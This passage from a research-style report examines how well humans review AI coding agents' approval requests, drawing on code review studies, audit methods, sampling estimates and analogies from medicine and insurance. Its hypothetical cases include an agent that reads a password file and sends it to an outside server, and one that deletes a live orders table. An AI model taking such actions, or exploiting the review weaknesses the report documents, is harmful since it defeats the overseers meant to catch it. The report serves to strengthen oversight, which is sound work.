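Technologists slowed down when the recommendation was wrong, yet they still made more mistakes than with no recommendation. Some may have sensed a problem but deferred to the recommendation anyway. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the paper's overall average of 2.2 seconds for wrong recommendations is inconsistent with its more detailed breakdown, which gives averages of 2.2 to 3.0 seconds.

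If reviewers hesitate in the same way over bad requests, the effect will be hard to find in a log. Individual decision times had a standard deviation of 1.9 seconds, so an analyst would need about 1,400 decisions on good requests and 1,400 on bad ones for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 seconds. If 1% of requests are bad, a reviewer would have to answer about 140,000 requests to see that many bad ones.

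### Seconds per decision as public evidence

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PXDX compared the code for each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it appropriate. When the two did not match, a doctor signed the refusal, often in a batch. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Like people who approve an AI agent's actions, the doctors were signing off on what software had proposed, although they were refusing payments.

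The reporters' figures come to about 100 hours of work for all 300,000 refusals. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the two months. Even if that doctor had spent eight hours a day on nothing else, each claim would have received less than ten seconds. This estimate uses only a count of decisions, so it does not depend on how Cigna measured time.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. None of the four objections it later sent ProPublica concerned the 1.2 seconds. Cigna (2023) described PXDX as simple software that matches codes after treatment and involves no artificial intelligence. A spokesperson told Healthcare Finance News that the company pays most PXDX claims automatically and that the refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims.

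These replies are more about how much harm the process could do than about whether anyone examined the refused claims. Alan Muney, who led the team that created PXDX, told ProPublica that its cases are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". If so, the short times resulted from the design and are little evidence of how diligent individual doctors were. The main dispute is over whether the law required a doctor to look. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of a class action against Cigna go ahead but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them (Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025)). Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed with the court.

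In the other well-known case, +972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. An intelligence officer told the magazine that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The magazine's anonymous sources said the system was known to be wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

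The 20-second figure rests on testimony, so the evidence is weaker than in the Cigna case, where reporters had the company's own records. The officer's account of what he checked is more informative than the time he took. Twenty seconds is enough to confirm that a target is male, but that check cannot catch a man whom the system has wrongly marked as a militant.

### Why a time target would backfire

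Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. An organisation worried about rubber-stamping might instead require reviewers to spend at least 15 seconds on every request. At 200 requests a day, that takes at least 50 minutes, much of it on commands like `npm test` that need only a glance. Reviewers would soon learn to open a request, answer an email and come back to approve it.

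The rule would also make approval times less useful as evidence of scrutiny. A two-second approval of a long, unfamiliar command is a strong sign that nobody read it, but under the rule the same careless reviewer would approve at 16 seconds, just like someone who had read every word. An organisation would learn more by setting no target and re-examining the fastest approvals of risky requests.

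## What has software code review shown about approving without reading?

In code review, a second person examines a change to a program before it joins the main code. The author submits the change as a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed. Reviewers can comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve.

Code reviewers customarily approve a change with "looks good to me", often shortened to LGTM. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) describes how the review tool Gerrit displays "Looks good to me, approved" beside the highest score a reviewer can pick. The wording is the same however long the reviewer spent on the code, even if they spent no time at all. Software teams worried about approval without reading long before AI agents existed, and public projects keep review records that researchers can analyse.

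### Speed, coverage and discussion

One early measure of thoroughness is the number of lines a reviewer covers in an hour. In 2006 Smart Bear, which sells review software, finished analysing 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco. By its own account on CM Crossroads, a website for software developers, reviewers who went faster found fewer defects per thousand lines. The company advised a limit of 400 to 500 lines an hour, or about eight seconds per line. It concluded that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour, or 3.6 seconds per line, probably wasn't looking at the code at all.

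The evidence for these limits is weaker than it sounds. Mike Conley, a developer who read the full study, notes that Smart Bear did not fully trust the defects logged in its own software, so it took the defect figures from the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. Review speed and defect density are also both calculated from the number of lines. A huge change that mostly renames things is quick to read and has few defects per line, so faster reviews would tend to find fewer defects per line even if every reviewer were equally careful.

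Reviewers may also find few defects because there were few to find. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the change for the reviewers beforehand, and those reviewers found almost nothing wrong. The authors may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. Smart Bear read 300 of the annotated reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and discussed other parts of the code. When an agent writes the description in an approval request, we likewise can't tell from the number of refusals whether the agent caught its own mistakes or the description narrowed what the human checked.

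McIntosh and colleagues used a better measure, the defects that developers fixed in the six months after a release. They studied two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and one release each of the imaging toolkits VTK and ITK. They first measured *coverage*, the share of changes with a review on record. After adjusting for other factors, such as earlier defects and the number of occasional contributors, higher coverage was associated with fewer defects in two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0.0, 18% of the components with a review on record for every change still had a defect after release, compared with 23% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

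They then took only the components with full coverage and counted three signs that a review had been a formality:

- Nobody but the author approved the change.
- The approval came faster than 200 lines an hour would allow.
- No other person commented on the change before its approval.

Components with more undiscussed changes had more defects in all three releases with enough data. Self-approval and haste were each linked to defects in only one release. The researchers estimated that a typical Qt 5.0.0 component would have five additional defects if authors were the only approvers of at least 84% of its changes. But they rounded every predicted fraction up to the next whole number, so a prediction of 4.1 would also have become five.

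These are associations, and neglect of the code could explain some of them. The least-discussed parts of Qt included code kept only for compatibility with an older version, and the team may have lost interest in maintaining it as well as reviewing it. Haste was measured as the time from upload to approval, which missed anyone who left a change for a day and then skimmed it in a minute.

### Comments per line since agents began writing code

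In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) applied similar measures to open-source AI projects on GitHub. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the period up to June 2026. In both periods, a person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier rate on those pull requests, and to 36% on pull requests with signs of AI use.

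The rate of comments per line can fall even if reviewers write as many comments as before. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. With the same number of comments, the rate would have dropped to 35% of its earlier level. The figures are therefore consistent with reviewers working about as hard as they used to but having nearly three times as much code to read. Each line probably gets less attention, though some of the extra lines may need less.

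Review was much rarer for the 42 accounts that used automation to submit pull requests in bulk, with at least 300 merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these pull requests in early 2024 and, by the lowest figure, fewer than 30% later. For everyone else, only 20% to 26% of pull requests received any line comments, so an approval without one is normal and is weak evidence about the reviewer.

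The number of comments also depends on the code. LeadDev, a trade publication, describes a year-long study of 3.52 million changes at a large technology company, in which AI-generated changes drew 1.39 times as many comments as other changes. Reviewers may have been more careful with the AI-generated changes, or those changes may have had more problems.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents wrote much of the review that did take place. When people took part, they were often telling the agent what to do next instead of giving an independent judgement. Measuring oversight by the number of human comments would therefore include those instructions.

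Bodkin and colleagues treat a fall in review comments as a reason to investigate, not as proof of inattention. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody on the team can, any release that depends on the work has to wait. An explanation is much harder to fake than an approval, but a team could still approve a change unread and study it only once an audit is announced, so Bodkin and colleagues recommend giving short notice.

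### Four hundred reviewers of agents' pull requests

*Habituation at the Gate* followed the same 400 people over about seven months of 2025, which gives it an advantage over comparisons between projects. Each person reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, and together they wrote 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 per person. The researchers compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change.

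The researchers also pooled the reviews and divided them into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time:

| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

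These approval rates look low next to the 97% for permission prompts in Claude Code because most reviews ended without a verdict. Among reviews that reached a verdict, the approval rate rose from 71% to 88%.

The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. This is mostly waiting time, so the increase suggests a growing backlog and doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

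The researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each of 343 reviewers to distinguish the effect of experience from that of the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them, but with the date for only 46%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, and a couple of dozen reviews are too few to separate them well. The typical size of a pull request hardly changed, so shorter changes don't explain the rise in approval, though a short change can still be hard to judge.

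The most informative check used pull requests that people had written in the same projects. The approval rate for these fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, by which time reviewers were approving agents' changes about ten percentage points more often. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had simply grown more lenient about everything. But the comparison pools reviewers instead of tracking each one, and the mix of work may have shifted. If developers gave agents more of the routine jobs, the changes they still wrote themselves would have been harder to approve.

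The rise was clearly larger than chance for only one agent, GitHub Copilot, at 9.1 points. Devin's rise of 3.8 points was within the margin of error, and the samples for the other two agents were too small to tell.

Besides justified trust and habituation, the researchers consider workload as an explanation: pull requests piled up, waited longer and eventually got approved. They favour habituation, made worse by workload, mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate stayed steady wrote about as many as before. The researchers argue that someone who had merely learned to trust an agent would approve more often but inspect just as thoroughly.

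That argument treats comments as a measure of inspection, but reviewers mostly comment when they object to something, so fewer objections mean fewer comments, whatever the reason. Suppose approvals never came with comments on particular lines and all other reviews averaged 1.40 of them. The rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% would then cut the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, nearly all of the observed drop to 0.79. If approvals averaged 0.4 comments, the rise would still account for more than half of the drop. The drop in comments therefore largely reflects the rise in approvals and adds little separate evidence of reduced inspection. Comparing comments on approved changes alone would be a fairer test.

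More importantly, the study did not measure the quality of the code. All four agents received updates during 2025, and if their work improved, even a perfectly attentive reviewer would have approved more of it and commented less. The study shows convincingly that these reviewers' behaviour changed, but it cannot rule out that better code justified the change.

Some evidence casts doubt on whether lighter review of agents' code was justified. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, an automatic scanner found security flaws in "vibe-coded" changes, where the agent wrote nearly everything, at about 3.8 times the rate for changes that people wrote alone. This comparison does not show whether agents were improving. They could have improved a great deal during 2025 and still have needed closer review than people did.

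Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving it. When doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Each person answered matching questions about both kinds of code, which may have encouraged them to describe a contrast. In the projects that *Habituation at the Gate* covers, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than humans' in January 2025 but more often by June.

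### Planted flaws

Experimenters who plant a flaw in code can count how many reviewers find it. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing staff holidays. The participants knew they were in a study of code review, but not that it concerned security. By contrast, the maintainers of the Linux kernel did not know of any experiment when academics sent them flawed patches.

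Some participants received code open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for ordinary text. Of these 80 people, 52 found the flaw. The others received code that accepted a number without checking whether it was negative, which a user could exploit, and only 14 of 66 found that flaw.

*Less is More* (2022) describes a later experiment in which 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of user registration code with two flaws. The code wrote users' passwords and email addresses to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, a scrambling method that attackers can break. Some participants received only general instructions, while others were told that the researchers were interested in security.

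| Planted flaw | Found with general instructions | Found when asked to look for security problems |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords in an error log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Broken password scrambling | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

A one-sentence instruction made a far bigger difference than anything the researchers added to it. Participants who also received a 22-item security checklist did no better, with detection rates of 46% and 57%. The only person who spotted the error log without prompting worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about this mistake. Another participant said they had focused on "code structure/readability/architecture instead of security".

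Hardly any of these reviewers were rubber-stamping. The researchers in both experiments removed participants who showed no sign of engaging with the task, so the detection rates describe people who looked at the code. In the earlier formula, s was close to 1, but k, the chance that scrutiny exposes the problem, was as low as 3%. A manager who saw one detection in 33 might wrongly conclude that the reviewers hadn't read the code, when they had read it with a different question in mind.

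Knowing that a flaw existed was not always enough either. Braz and colleagues told participants who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability and invited them to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. In total, 60 of the 146 participants never found their flaw. Some lacked the necessary knowledge, and eight thought that an ordinary bug the researchers had also planted was the vulnerability.

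About half of the participants found the ordinary bug, but finding it did little to predict who would find the security flaw. A reviewer's score on one kind of planted problem may therefore be a poor guide to their score on another. For example, an organisation that tested its reviewers only with `rm -rf` commands would learn little about whether they would notice an agent sending customer data to the wrong address.

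Neither experiment included a flawless version of the code, so neither gives a proper false alarm rate. This matters less than it would for approval requests, because participants had to identify the flaw and could not succeed by objecting to everything.

A newer experiment by Singh, Sovrano and colleagues does include both sound and faulty code. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed correction, which was right for some participants and wrong for others. The researchers also varied the code's complexity and whether the correction was labelled as the work of a person or an AI. Participants accepted wrong corrections more often when the code was complex. The researchers detected no effect from the label, which gives little support to the extra strictness that Rahman's respondents described. If the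 same holds for agents' requests, reviewers will be more likely to approve a bad action when it is part of a long, complicated command.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

An organisation probably can't use people's code review records to judge how carefully they consider approval requests. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of careful code reviewers often approved some type of action without close review, nearly as large a share as among other developers.

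The survey does not prove that the two habits are unrelated. With this many respondents, the odds of approving an action with little scrutiny could be anywhere from 59% lower to 42% higher for careful code reviewers. The measure is also coarse, since someone who skimmed only requests for internet access and studied the other six types of action counts the same as someone who skimmed all seven. However, the researchers tested each type separately and found no reliable link between skimming it and general care over code.

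The two tasks differ in ways that could explain this. A code reviewer examines a finished change, can return to it later and can often rely on automated tests to catch some mistakes. An approval request usually arrives in the middle of a task, and the reviewer must predict what a command will do before it runs. Suppose an agent fixing a login page asks to read a file of passwords and then to send its contents to an outside server, and a developer approves both actions. The passwords have already leaked by the time the same developer reviews the code, but the finished change might consist of three correct lines that a careful reviewer would be right to approve.

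Habits of delegation may also play a part. Developers who gave their agents more independence tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards instead. Developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were also more likely to approve without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

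Some of these developers may have had good reasons. Of all respondents, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, which could partly replace close reading of each request. The survey had no question about which actions developers had pre-approved in their settings.

Respondents took care over code, but half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with what agents produce.

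Wu and colleagues suggest that approval requests should preview which files or resources an action will touch and how it will change them, so that the reviewer can examine something as concrete as a code change. They leave open whether such previews would improve reviewers' decisions or only make reviewers more confident in them.

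## How can an auditor tell whether required checks were carried out?

An organisation can require reviewers to take certain steps before they approve an action, such as confirming that a backup exists before an agent deletes a database. In an observational audit, an auditor watches a reviewer or reads a log, and marks each required step as done or not done. The mark doesn't depend on the outcome, so a reviewer who approves a deletion without checking for a backup fails that item even if the deletion does no harm.

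Auditors who check whether reviewers carried out each required step learn something from every approval, even when bad actions are rare. Surgeons operate on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body in roughly 1 to 5 of every 10,000 procedures. Treadwell, Lucas and Tsou (2013) note in *Surgical checklists* that a study large enough to show a reduction in such errors would be unfeasible. An observer needs to watch far fewer operations to learn whether a team skips its checks.

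Many organisations rely on a signed form, which records only someone's claim that the checks were done. Medical researchers have compared such claims with what was done.

### Surgical checklists in the records and on video

Surgical teams use the World Health Organization's safety checklist to confirm details such as the patient's identity before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter, Hawkins and colleagues, 2012) examined its use at a children's hospital. According to Treadwell and colleagues, the electronic records showed 100% compliance, but teams completed more than 7 of the 13 required items on only 4 of 172 checklists.

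A field note in *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, for example, describes a nurse who filled in the checklist during an operation and put it on top of a cupboard. The nurse had spoken quietly to one of the surgical residents and to nobody else.

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video and sound recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with the checklist records, item by item. They counted an item as done if someone said it aloud at the right stage. Teams completed 47% of the items on average, while the records showed 89%.

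| Checklist item | Operations where the video showed it (of 45) | Operations where the record showed it (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before anaesthesia | 45 | 39 |
| Site of the operation, before anaesthesia | 21 | 45 |
| Working pulse oximeter, which monitors blood oxygen | 1 | 36 |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 2 | 31 |
| Essential scans on display | 1 | 31 |
| Introduction of the team | 3 | 43 |

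The records overstated how often teams covered most items, but they also left out six identity checks that took place. Nurses seem to have ticked boxes in blocks. They ticked five of the items due before anaesthesia in exactly the same 31 operations, although on video the teams mentioned one of those items in 30 operations and the other four in 5, 2, 1 and 1. An auditor could look for the same pattern in the forms that reviewers fill in before approving an agent's action.

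Part of the gap depends on which checks count as done. Staff checked the oximeter and the anaesthesia machine silently, so the researchers marked both items as missed. Teams also counted sponges and instruments in every operation, but often too early to qualify for the final stage of the checklist. Giving full credit for these checks would raise the observed share by roughly ten percentage points but leave it far below 89%.

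### Second checks of children's medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a child receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. They noted whether the second nurse checked each dose independently or was *primed*, meaning that the first nurse shared information that might influence the answer, for instance by asking "That's 5 millilitres, isn't it?"

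The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or missing | 231 | 6.5% |

Counting only completed checks would give a compliance rate of about 94%. To find errors, a researcher who did not know which doses had been double-checked compared the observers' notes with the patients' medical records. Mandatory double-checks made no clear difference. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the plausible range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. When nurses double-checked without being required to, the odds were 29% lower, with a plausible range of 5% to 46% lower.

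The difference between the two estimates is small enough to be chance, and the nurses who volunteered a check may have been more careful in other ways, so the results don't establish that people pay more attention when they choose to check than when they have to. Only 36 of the mandatory checks were independent, too few to show how well independent checks work. The hospital spent a great deal of time on checks, an average of 6.4 minutes each, with no clear benefit where the rules required them.

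An approval request usually also primes the reviewer, because it shows the agent's description beside the command. The check would be independent only if the reviewer worked out what the command does before reading the description.

### How a visible auditor changes behaviour

People often behave differently when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) measured it in two hospital units. For eight months, an electronic system recorded every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers and tracked the auditors who came to watch staff clean their hands.

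Staff used each dispenser within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times an hour for dispensers out of sight at the same time. In the few minutes before the auditors arrived, the rate in the corridors they visited was only 1.50, which suggests that they had not simply visited busy corridors. Inside patients' rooms, the rate did not change significantly.

A study in a São Paulo intensive care unit, *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, measured how often staff cleaned their hands when they should have. While observers were present, they recorded 64.7% compliance and an electronic system recorded 70.6%. When they were absent, the system recorded 40.3%. The unobserved period included nights, so the comparison isn't exact, but the drop is much larger than the difference between the two methods.

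Staff also warn one another. An auditor interviewed for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* described a nurse going into a room to tell colleagues, "Oh, they're out there observing. Wash your hands." In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman, Matelski and colleagues (2020) used electronic monitoring to follow two wards after auditors left and found that the improvement was temporary.

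According to an expert group's *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, the effect of being observed depends on how many opportunities there are to observe, how low compliance normally is and how easy it is to comply. The effect is probably large when people approve an agent's actions, since requests are frequent, many reviewers admit to skipping checks, and opening a file takes one click. An auditor who sits beside a reviewer will therefore probably see unusually careful work.

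Logs can help estimate how much an auditor's presence changes a reviewer's behavior. If a reviewer opens the backup record before 90% of deletions when an auditor is present and before 40% at other times, the auditor should also doubt the reviewer's observed score on steps that leave no trace. Logging can also change behavior, though to a lesser degree. Reviewers who know that an employer counts certain clicks may click without reading.

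Scores based on observation can still show improvement if the way checks are observed stays the same. For *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist*, trained observers assessed 873 operations over three years, while the hospital ran safety workshops, adapted the checklist and introduced report cards. Adherence rose from 30% to 96%, according to ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation. Observers were present from the start, so their presence alone does not explain the rise. But the hospital had clarified what it expected, so staff may have learned what the observers were looking for.

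### An audit sheet for a database deletion

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space. The agent asks a reviewer, Gina, to approve `DROP TABLE orders_2023`, which deletes a table from a database along with everything in it. The description reads "Remove old orders table". Gina's company requires five checks before such an approval. She ticks a box confirming that she has done them all and approves the request at 10:04. That afternoon, an auditor who doesn't know what happened to the table examines the logs, questions Gina and fills in this sheet:

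| Required step | Trace in the logs | What only watching or asking can show | Finding for Gina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the database | Opening the connection details | Whether she noticed that it was the live one | **Done.** Opened the details at 10:02 and correctly names the live database |
| Compare the deletion with the user's task | Opening the user's instructions | Whether she considered if the user meant this table | **Not done.** No trace, and she cannot say whether the user meant it |
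| Find out how much data would go | A query that counts the rows | Whether she thought about the result | **Done.** Counted 1.2 million orders at 10:03 and remembers "about a million" |
| Find out what still uses the table | A search of the company's code | A conversation with a colleague | **Unconfirmed.** No search, but she says a colleague told her that nothing uses it |
| Confirm that a recent backup exists | Opening the backup record | Whether she checked that it includes this table | **Too late.** Opened the record at 10:06 |

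The form shows all five checks as done, but the auditor can confirm only that Gina did two of them in time. Asking the colleague might settle whether she did a third. Recording "unconfirmed" separately from "not done" avoids penalising Gina for a check that she did but that left no trace, like the silent oximeter checks in Copenhagen.

An auditor should choose approvals at random and score them without knowing the outcome, because knowing that a disaster followed can make gaps in the log look like negligence. It also helps to have two auditors score some of the same approvals separately, to check whether they apply the scoring sheet the same way. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers confirmed the backup in time for 30 of 50 sampled deletions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%.

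The sheet should also have room for the reason a step was missed, because a reprimand won't fix some causes. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a research review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the barriers to double-checking.

If a company kept its approval screen locked until the reviewer had opened all five pages, everyone would score five out of five, and the score would no longer distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. A better design would have software confirm that a backup exists and leave Gina to judge whether the user wanted the table deleted.

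### Asking reviewers what they checked

Gina's interview applies the idea behind Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits to a single approval. The auditor asks Gina to explain her decision without reopening the request. The most useful questions have answers that the auditor can verify and that Gina could not easily guess. Someone who never looked at the request would have an even chance of guessing whether it involved the live database or a test copy, but would probably not know that the table held about a million orders.

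The auditor should ask soon after the approval, because a wrong answer a week later may only mean that Gina has forgotten. A right answer is good evidence that she knew the fact, though she may have learned it after approving. If she opened the record of last night's backup two minutes after approving, she could probably still describe the backup accurately.

Asking people what they *usually* check gives much weaker evidence. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and turned their answers into options for a survey, which 115 others completed. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. When handling requests, 31.8% said they check the file named and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. One interviewee said they ask the agent to justify a deletion and, if the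 reason is good, prefer to do the deletion themselves. The same interviewee also relies on backups and Git, a tool that keeps earlier versions of files, to make mistakes recoverable.

These answers can help an auditor decide what to put on an audit sheet, but they cannot show how often people take the steps. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, although fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. Respondents also chose from prepared lists, which can prompt people to claim habits they would not otherwise have mentioned. More than half (57.9%) wanted persistent information or audit logs.

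### Checking without noticing

A person can carry out every step of a check in front of an observer without thinking about it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers recorded 29 medication errors that a double-check could still have stopped, but the double-checks stopped none of them. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the mistake. An audit sheet would still have marked that step as checked.

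People can also notice problems without following the prescribed steps. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving patients strong painkillers, participants carried out a median of one of the seven double-check items but identified or avoided a median of six of the eight errors and hazards.

An audit of the required steps cannot replace measuring the detection rate, but it can help explain a low rate by showing whether reviewers skipped the steps or took them and still missed the problems.

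## How can re-checking approved actions estimate what was missed?

Every bad action that a reviewer misses is among the approved ones. A company could count the misses by examining all its approvals again, with more care and better information, but that usually costs too much. Instead, it can re-review a random sample and estimate the total from that.

### From a sample to a detection rate

Suppose a company's reviewers approved 10,000 actions in three months and refused 300. The company could adapt a method for checking legal document searches that Grossman and Cormack (2020) set out in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*:

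1. Draw a random sample of the approved actions, say 300, so that each has the same chance of selection whether or not anyone complained about it.
2. Shuffle in the refused actions.
3. Give the mixture to people who know the systems involved and can find out what the user wanted, without telling them which actions the first reviewers approved.
4. Count the bad actions in the sample of approvals and scale up to estimate the misses.
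5. Count the bad actions among the refusals. These are the ones the reviewers caught.

With C for the number caught, N for all approvals, n for the sample and b for the bad actions in it,

detection rate ≈ C / (C + N × b/n)

Suppose 50 of the 300 refused actions were bad. The estimate then depends on how many bad actions turn up in the sample of approvals:

| Bad actions in the sample | Estimated misses | Plausible range of misses | Estimated detection rate | Plausible range |
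|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0 | 0 to 100 | 100% | 33% to 100% |
| 3 of 300 | 100 | 21 to 289 | 33% | 15% to 70% |
| 10 of 300 | 333 | 160 to 605 | 13% | 8% to 24% |

The top row uses the *rule of three*. If a random sample of n items contains no bad ones, the true share of bad items is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. If a share x of approvals are bad, the chance that 300 random ones include none is (1 − x)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when x is about 1%, so the 10,000 approvals could include up to 100 misses.

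So if a re-check of 300 approvals finds no bad actions, the reviewers may have missed anywhere from none to two thirds of all bad actions. Finding ten bad actions in the sample is much more informative, because even the highest catch rate consistent with that result is poor. To show that its reviewers caught at least 50 of 60 bad actions, or 83%, the company would have to re-check about a quarter of all 10,000 approvals and find nothing wrong.

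Re-review can still tell apart reviewers with similar approval rates, such as Finn, who refuses only 10% of bad actions, and Eva, who refuses 90%. If 1% of requests are bad, a sample of 300 approvals would have a 94% chance of containing at least one bad action if Finn made them, and a 27% chance if Eva did.

### Sampling risky actions more heavily

A random sample of 300 approvals consists mostly of low-risk commands like `npm test`. An auditor can learn more from the same number of checks by using *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the approvals into groups and sampling the risky group more heavily. The risky group could include actions that deleted data, sent it outside the company or changed a live system.

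| | High-risk | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| Approved actions | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Actions sampled | 200 | 100 |
| Bad actions found | 20 | 0 |
| Approvals that each sampled action represents | 5 | 90 |
| Estimated misses | 100 | 0 |
| Plausible range of misses | 62 to 150 | 0 to 270 |

The auditor must weight each group by its size. An auditor who pooled the groups' samples and found 20 bad actions in 300 would estimate 667 misses instead of 100.

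If all 50 of the bad actions that reviewers caught were high-risk, the detection rate for high-risk actions is again about 33%, but the plausible range shrinks from 15–70% to 25–45%. However, the auditor learns less about routine actions. The 100 routine actions checked were all fine, but reviewers could still have missed as many as 270 bad ones, and a single bad action in the sample would have added 90 to the estimate. Sampling risky actions more heavily therefore makes most sense when they would cause nearly all the serious harm. The auditor should also sort actions into risk groups before anyone judges the sample, without relying on the agent's descriptions of them.

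### Cervical smears

US law has long required this kind of second look in laboratories that examine cervical smears for signs of cancer. Federal regulations in the eCFR require each laboratory to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that its screeners read as negative, including some chosen at random and some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A supervisor or an experienced screener must do this before the laboratory reports the patient's result.

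That timing lets the laboratory correct a miss before it affects the patient. An agent's approved command usually runs at once, so a second reviewer may find a bad deletion only after the data is gone. A company could copy the rule by holding a random share of high-risk actions for a second review. This would help it estimate how many bad actions reviewers approve, but it could stop only those in the sample. If screeners had missed 100 abnormal smears, a random 10% sample would contain about ten of them, and the laboratory would still report the other 90 or so as negative.

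When a patient turns out to have cancer or a serious precancerous change, the laboratory must also re-examine any negative smears from the previous five years that it still has. A company could likewise re-check past approvals after an incident. This finds misses efficiently, but it can't be used to estimate the total number of misses, because the cases are not a random sample and the reviewer knows that something went wrong later.

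The regulation also requires a supervisor to use the re-review results to limit how many slides each screener examines, and to reconsider that limit at least every six months. Laboratories must count the negative smears reclassified as abnormal on a second look, but the required statistics do not include a detection rate.

### Why radiologists find so few of one another's errors

Radiologists have re-checked each other's reports through RADPEER, an American College of Radiology programme in which more than 10,000 radiologists had taken part by 2013. A radiologist reading a patient's new scan also looks at an earlier one and scores a colleague's report on it. A score of 1 means agreement, and a score of 4 means the colleague missed a diagnosis that radiologists should almost always make.

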